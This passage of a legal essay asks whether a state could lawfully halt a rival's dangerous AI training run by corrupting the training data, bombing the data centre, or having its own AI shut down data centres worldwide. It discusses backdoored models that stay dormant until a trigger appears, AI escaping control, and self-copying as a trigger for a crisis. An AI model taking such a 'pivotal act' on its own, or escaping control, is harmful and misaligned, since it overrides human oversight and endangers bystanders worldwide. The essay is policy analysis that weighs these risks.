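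A could argue instead that B broke the law first. A wronged state may take countermeasures, which means breaking an obligation to the wrongdoer to make it comply. States have a duty to prevent activities on their territory from seriously harming other countries. Martin and Moore (2025), in *Geoengineering Wars and Atmospheric Governance*, trace this duty to an arbitration over fumes that drifted from a Canadian smelter into the United States. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues from the right to life that no aim, however worthwhile, could justify developing AI if people lost control of it and died out as a result.

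Countermeasures seem to be A's most promising legal argument for the cyber operation, but A would have to show that this particular training run breaches B's duty. If A is wrong about that, its own operation is unlawful. Countermeasures must not involve force, and a state must normally call on the other to comply before taking them.

The worldwide shutdown is much harder to defend. If A's AI destroyed chips or put data centres out of action for a long time, many governments would call that force. The shutdown would also hit dozens of countries that had done nothing, so even a valid claim of self-defence against B would not cover it.

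### The plea of necessity

A could also plead necessity under Article 25. The plea would start strongly, because the survival of humanity is plainly an essential interest. It is also a broader interest than Britain's in its beaches or Hungary's in its wells, since A would be protecting everyone, including the people of B.

Imminence is much harder to prove. The training run will end in six weeks, but nobody knows whether it will produce a dangerous system. The International Court accepted a distant peril as imminent only if it was "certain and inevitable", and even A's more worried experts think this one will probably not happen. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes current assessments of AI capabilities as imprecise and often wrong.

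A could point out that concern about AI in general is scientifically respectable. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, in which 38 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform people at all tasks. But a survey about AI in general is not evidence about B's system. Kurosaki doubts that even a state whose own AI had been secretly corrupted could show a grave and imminent peril, because the damage might lie dormant. A would have less evidence of such a peril than that state.

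A also has lawful means it has not tried. It could tell B what it fears, propose joint tests, ask other governments to press for a delay, or offer to pause its own project if B pauses too. Any of these might fail, but Article 25 does not allow a state to skip them because they are less convenient.

The three responses also weaken the case for one another. If corrupting the data would work, bombing is not the only way. If one data centre is the danger, there is no need to disable all the others. A might answer that stopping B would only delay the danger by a few months, until another company built the same thing, so only a worldwide shutdown would work. But then the peril would be the whole course of AI development rather than B's training run, and A would have to prove that this broader peril is imminent.

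The plea also fails if the act seriously impairs other states' essential interests. Bombing a nuclear power could start a war that kills hundreds of millions of people. A's own AI might escape control while carrying out the shutdown, which could also cut off hospitals and banks that depend on the same data centres. A court would have to compare several catastrophes whose probabilities nobody can measure.

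A's own contribution to the emergency also matters. Rendall and colleagues argue that racing for superintelligence encourages everyone to cut corners on safety. They do not think China is yet bent on such a race, and warn the United States against provoking one. Martin and Kelly, in *The Global Risk in Trump’s AI Action Plan*, similarly accuse the American plan of July 2025 of starting an arms race while removing regulation. A state that had done this would struggle to argue that its contribution was only incidental. It could reply that B's company made its own decisions, and the Argentine cases showed that the outcome can depend heavily on how far back a tribunal looks. In the case of the worldwide shutdown, however, A could hardly deny that it had raced, since only the leader in the race would have an AI capable of carrying out the shutdown.

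Without the plea, A would still be physically able to act, but it would have to answer for what it did. Denying the plea may therefore be less perverse than it seems, even if the danger is real and A is one of the few states able to stop it.

The plea of necessity does not cover the use of force, so A could not rely on it for the strike and probably could not for the shutdown. A could still invoke it mainly for the cyber operation, though it may not need to.

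### Why a company cannot use the plea

An AI developer that carried out a pivotal act on its own could not rely on Article 25, which is a defence for states accused of breaking an international obligation. A company that disabled foreign data centres would be subject to the criminal and civil law of each country where it did damage. Some of those countries allow a necessity defence, like the one the hiker in the snowstorm might use, but the company would have to persuade each country's courts separately.

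If the company acted on its government's instructions, international law would treat the act as the government's own, and the government would need the defence. If the company acted alone but its home government knew of the plan, that government would have a duty to try to stop it. This follows from the International Court's rule, quoted by Martin and Moore, that a state may not knowingly allow its territory to be used against the rights of others.

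### Evidence, reversibility and outside approval

The lists of conditions written after Kosovo were meant for cases in which the law gives no clear permission, so A might hope to do better under them. Its first problem would be evidence. In 1962, anyone with some training could recognize missiles in a photograph. A's evidence would be leaked test results and expert opinion, and publishing it could warn B or help other developers build the same system. A could still show it privately to a few governments with no stake in the race. If A chose to corrupt the data, it would probably show nobody, because the operation depends on B not noticing.

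The cyber operation is the most proportionate of the three, but it could backfire. Kurosaki notes that a poisoned model may behave normally until a particular trigger appears, and that safety training can fail to remove the hidden behaviour and may even conceal it. A fears that no one can control this system, and tampering might make it even less predictable. Openly interrupting the run, for instance by cutting the data centre's power, would be cruder but safer, and B could restart the run if A turned out to be wrong.

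B could rebuild a bombed data centre, but it could not bring back the people killed there. Only A could reverse the worldwide shutdown, and only if it still controlled its own AI. No other state would have the means to overrule A.

B would veto any request for Security Council approval. A public debate in the General Assembly would give B time to move the project, and two-thirds of governments are unlikely to recommend an attack on a nuclear power because of a disputed forecast. A could act first and seek approval later, but that seldom works.

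### Extinction allows no second chance

The best argument for acting anyway is that extinction would leave nobody to correct the mistake of waiting. When Britain waited ten days to bomb the *Torrey Canyon*, oil reached its beaches and people cleaned it up. If A waits until it is certain, it may be too late to do anything. Taken at face value, a one-in-five chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 1.6 billion expected deaths, compared with perhaps a few dozen in a data centre.

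The precautionary principle of environmental law is a poor guide to whether A should attack, though it seems to point the same way. Martin and Kelly describe it as a duty to act against an enormous harm even while scientists are unsure how likely it is, but they use it to argue for a treaty on AI. Martin and Moore show that supporters and opponents of geoengineering both invoke precaution, because acting and not acting are both dangerous. Attacking would also be dangerous, because a war between nuclear powers might leave no second chance either.

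The best reply is that the same argument would justify an attack by any actor who believes it. If the feared harm is large enough, even a tiny probability of it outweighs the deaths an attack would cause, so the actor needs very little evidence. B could use the argument against A, and with good reason if A is building an AI that can disable everyone else's. A company could use it too, as could a smaller state that distrusts both A and B, and the argument gives no way to tell which of them is right.

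Even careful actors would face a statistical problem that the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named the *unilateralist's curse*. Suppose that five actors could each stop the project, that stopping it is unnecessary, and that each has an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging it necessary. The chance that all five hold back is 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent, so the chance that at least one acts is about 41 per cent. With ten actors, it rises to about 65 per cent.

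If at least three of the five had to agree, the chance of a mistaken action would fall below 1 per cent. But the group would also miss more real emergencies. If each actor has an even chance of recognizing one, at least one of the five will recognize it about 97 per cent of the time, but three or more will recognize it only half the time. Anyone who thinks missing a real emergency would be far worse than a mistaken attack may therefore prefer to let each actor decide alone.

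The assumption that the five governments judge independently also matters, because they might read the same leaked test and consult the same experts. If they always made the same mistakes, the chance of a wrongful action would be only 10 per cent, but a vote would not reduce it. Government A should at least ask why four other governments with similar information have not acted. They may think the danger is exaggerated, or they may be hoping that A will take the risk for them.

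### The comparison with solar geoengineering

Scholars of solar geoengineering have already studied the problem of one state acting on the whole planet. The most discussed technique is to spray sulphur dioxide or similar particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight and cool the earth. Martin and Moore consider it effective and within the means of many states and even some companies. It could also shift rainfall and damage the ozone layer. Martin and Moore call this a "free-driver" problem, because one state can cheaply get the cooling it wants while everyone shares the risks.

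This describes a reckless AI developer better than it describes a state that bombs the developer, since that state takes on large risks itself. It does fit the worldwide shutdown, which would leave A as the only owner of advanced AI.

Martin and Moore find the legal limits on geoengineering weak. No treaty was written to govern it, and the 1977 convention on environmental modification bans only military or other hostile use. In 2010 the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity recommended that governments allow no geoengineering projects affecting biodiversity until scientists had studied the risks, but this was not binding, and the United States is not a party. General international law arguably requires a state to assess and minimize the risks, consult the states it may harm, and take responsibility for any damage. Martin and Moore doubt that these duties would do much to deter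 a state beforehand. They also fear that other states might use force to stop the spraying.

Similar duties would presumably apply to A. It cannot give B the date of an air strike, but it could tell B about its fears weeks earlier without revealing any plan. It would also have to find out who else depends on the data centre. For a worldwide shutdown, it would have to consult almost every government.

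Geoengineering also shows how hard a unilateral intervention can be to stop. If a state ended the spraying while greenhouse gas levels remained high, temperatures would rise quickly. Martin and Moore see a "cynical logic" in starting anyway, because other states would then have to keep the programme going. An AI shutdown might create a similar problem. If A held back everyone else's projects for ten years while chips and knowledge accumulated, many developers could advance rapidly at the same time once it stopped, so governments that had opposed the shutdown might want it to continue.

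Some scholars judge geoengineering by the moral rules for war. Floyd (2023), in *Solar Geoengineering*, compares two such proposals. Elizabeth Chalecki and Lisa Ferrari would require the Security Council's approval. Kyle Fruh and Marcus Hedahl would let a democratic state that respects human rights act without that approval if climate change threatened to submerge the country or make it uninhabitable. Floyd objects that Chalecki and Ferrari end up with a theory of global governance, which gives no guidance on a state that acts alone. Floyd also objects that Fruh and Hedahl set the threshold too high.

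Her own theory requires neither approval nor consent. The threat to survival must be objectively real and sufficiently probable, and what the actor defends must be worth defending. The actor must sincerely intend to protect it, expect to do more good than harm, and have a better chance of success than with less harmful alternatives. This is more lenient than Article 25, because A could skip talks with B if it had good grounds to think they would fail. But A would still have to show that the threat is sufficiently probable, which is also the weakest point of its legal plea.

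Floyd leaves out consent partly because she thinks it protects the actor more than the victims, who could hardly complain if they had agreed to a measure that went wrong. That is a fair point about consent once given, but requiring consent also lets people refuse. Floyd mentions that the Sami oppose geoengineering even though warming threatens their reindeer herding. The people in A's case would include billions who had never heard of B's project.

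### Safeguards that states could agree beforehand

If B agrees in advance that others may halt a dangerous training run, A can halt one on the agreed terms without breaking an obligation or pleading emergency. Martin and Kelly think a narrow binding treaty, with reporting and verification, might be feasible if it covered only the conditions under which companies develop the most advanced AI. The leading states could start among themselves, as happened with the Partial Test Ban Treaty. Martin and Kelly take some encouragement from the Biological Weapons Convention, which has 189 parties although compliance is very hard to check. But the Soviet Union joined the convention and then ran a huge secret weapons programme.

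*Evidence standards.* The Centre for International Law's *We Need a Plan for When Superintelligent AI Breaks Loose* summarizes the lawyer Jon Truby's proposal for a UN-backed plan with agreed warning signs, triggers for a crisis and a single authorized channel for communication. The proposal covers an AI that has already escaped, but governments could also define triggers for the period before an escape. One might be that a system copied itself to outside computers during a test, and that laboratories in two other countries repeated the result. Inspectors could then examine the site. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, a state would have to open a suspected site within 24 hours of a decision to inspect it, and both the inspected state and the accuser would approve the inspectors. In A's case, that would leave more than five weeks to spare. An inspection would be harder to block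 if it needed the votes of three out of five states instead of the consensus that the draft requires.

An emergency order could lapse after, say, two weeks unless the states that issued it voted to renew it. The Libya mandate had no time limit. A short order makes sense only if the measure is reversible. Scher and colleagues propose chips that an international body could switch off remotely, which would pause a training run without killing anyone. They admit that current technology probably has security flaws that would let owners evade monitoring. A remote switch would also be an obvious target for hackers and would give great power to whoever controlled it.

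*Outside review.* People from neither A nor B should examine the evidence before the action if there is time, and otherwise within a fixed period afterwards. They would need access to secret intelligence and the right to publish their conclusion. Without a fixed deadline, the review could take years, as the International Atomic Energy Agency's work on al-Kibar did.

*Compensation.* Article 27 leaves the question of compensation open. An agreement could settle it by making states contribute to a fund beforehand. The fund would compensate hospitals and other bystanders in every case, but B's company only if the alarm proved false. B would then have less to lose by agreeing to a pause, and A would have a reason to check its evidence. A rich government, however, might consider the payment a small price for delaying a rival.
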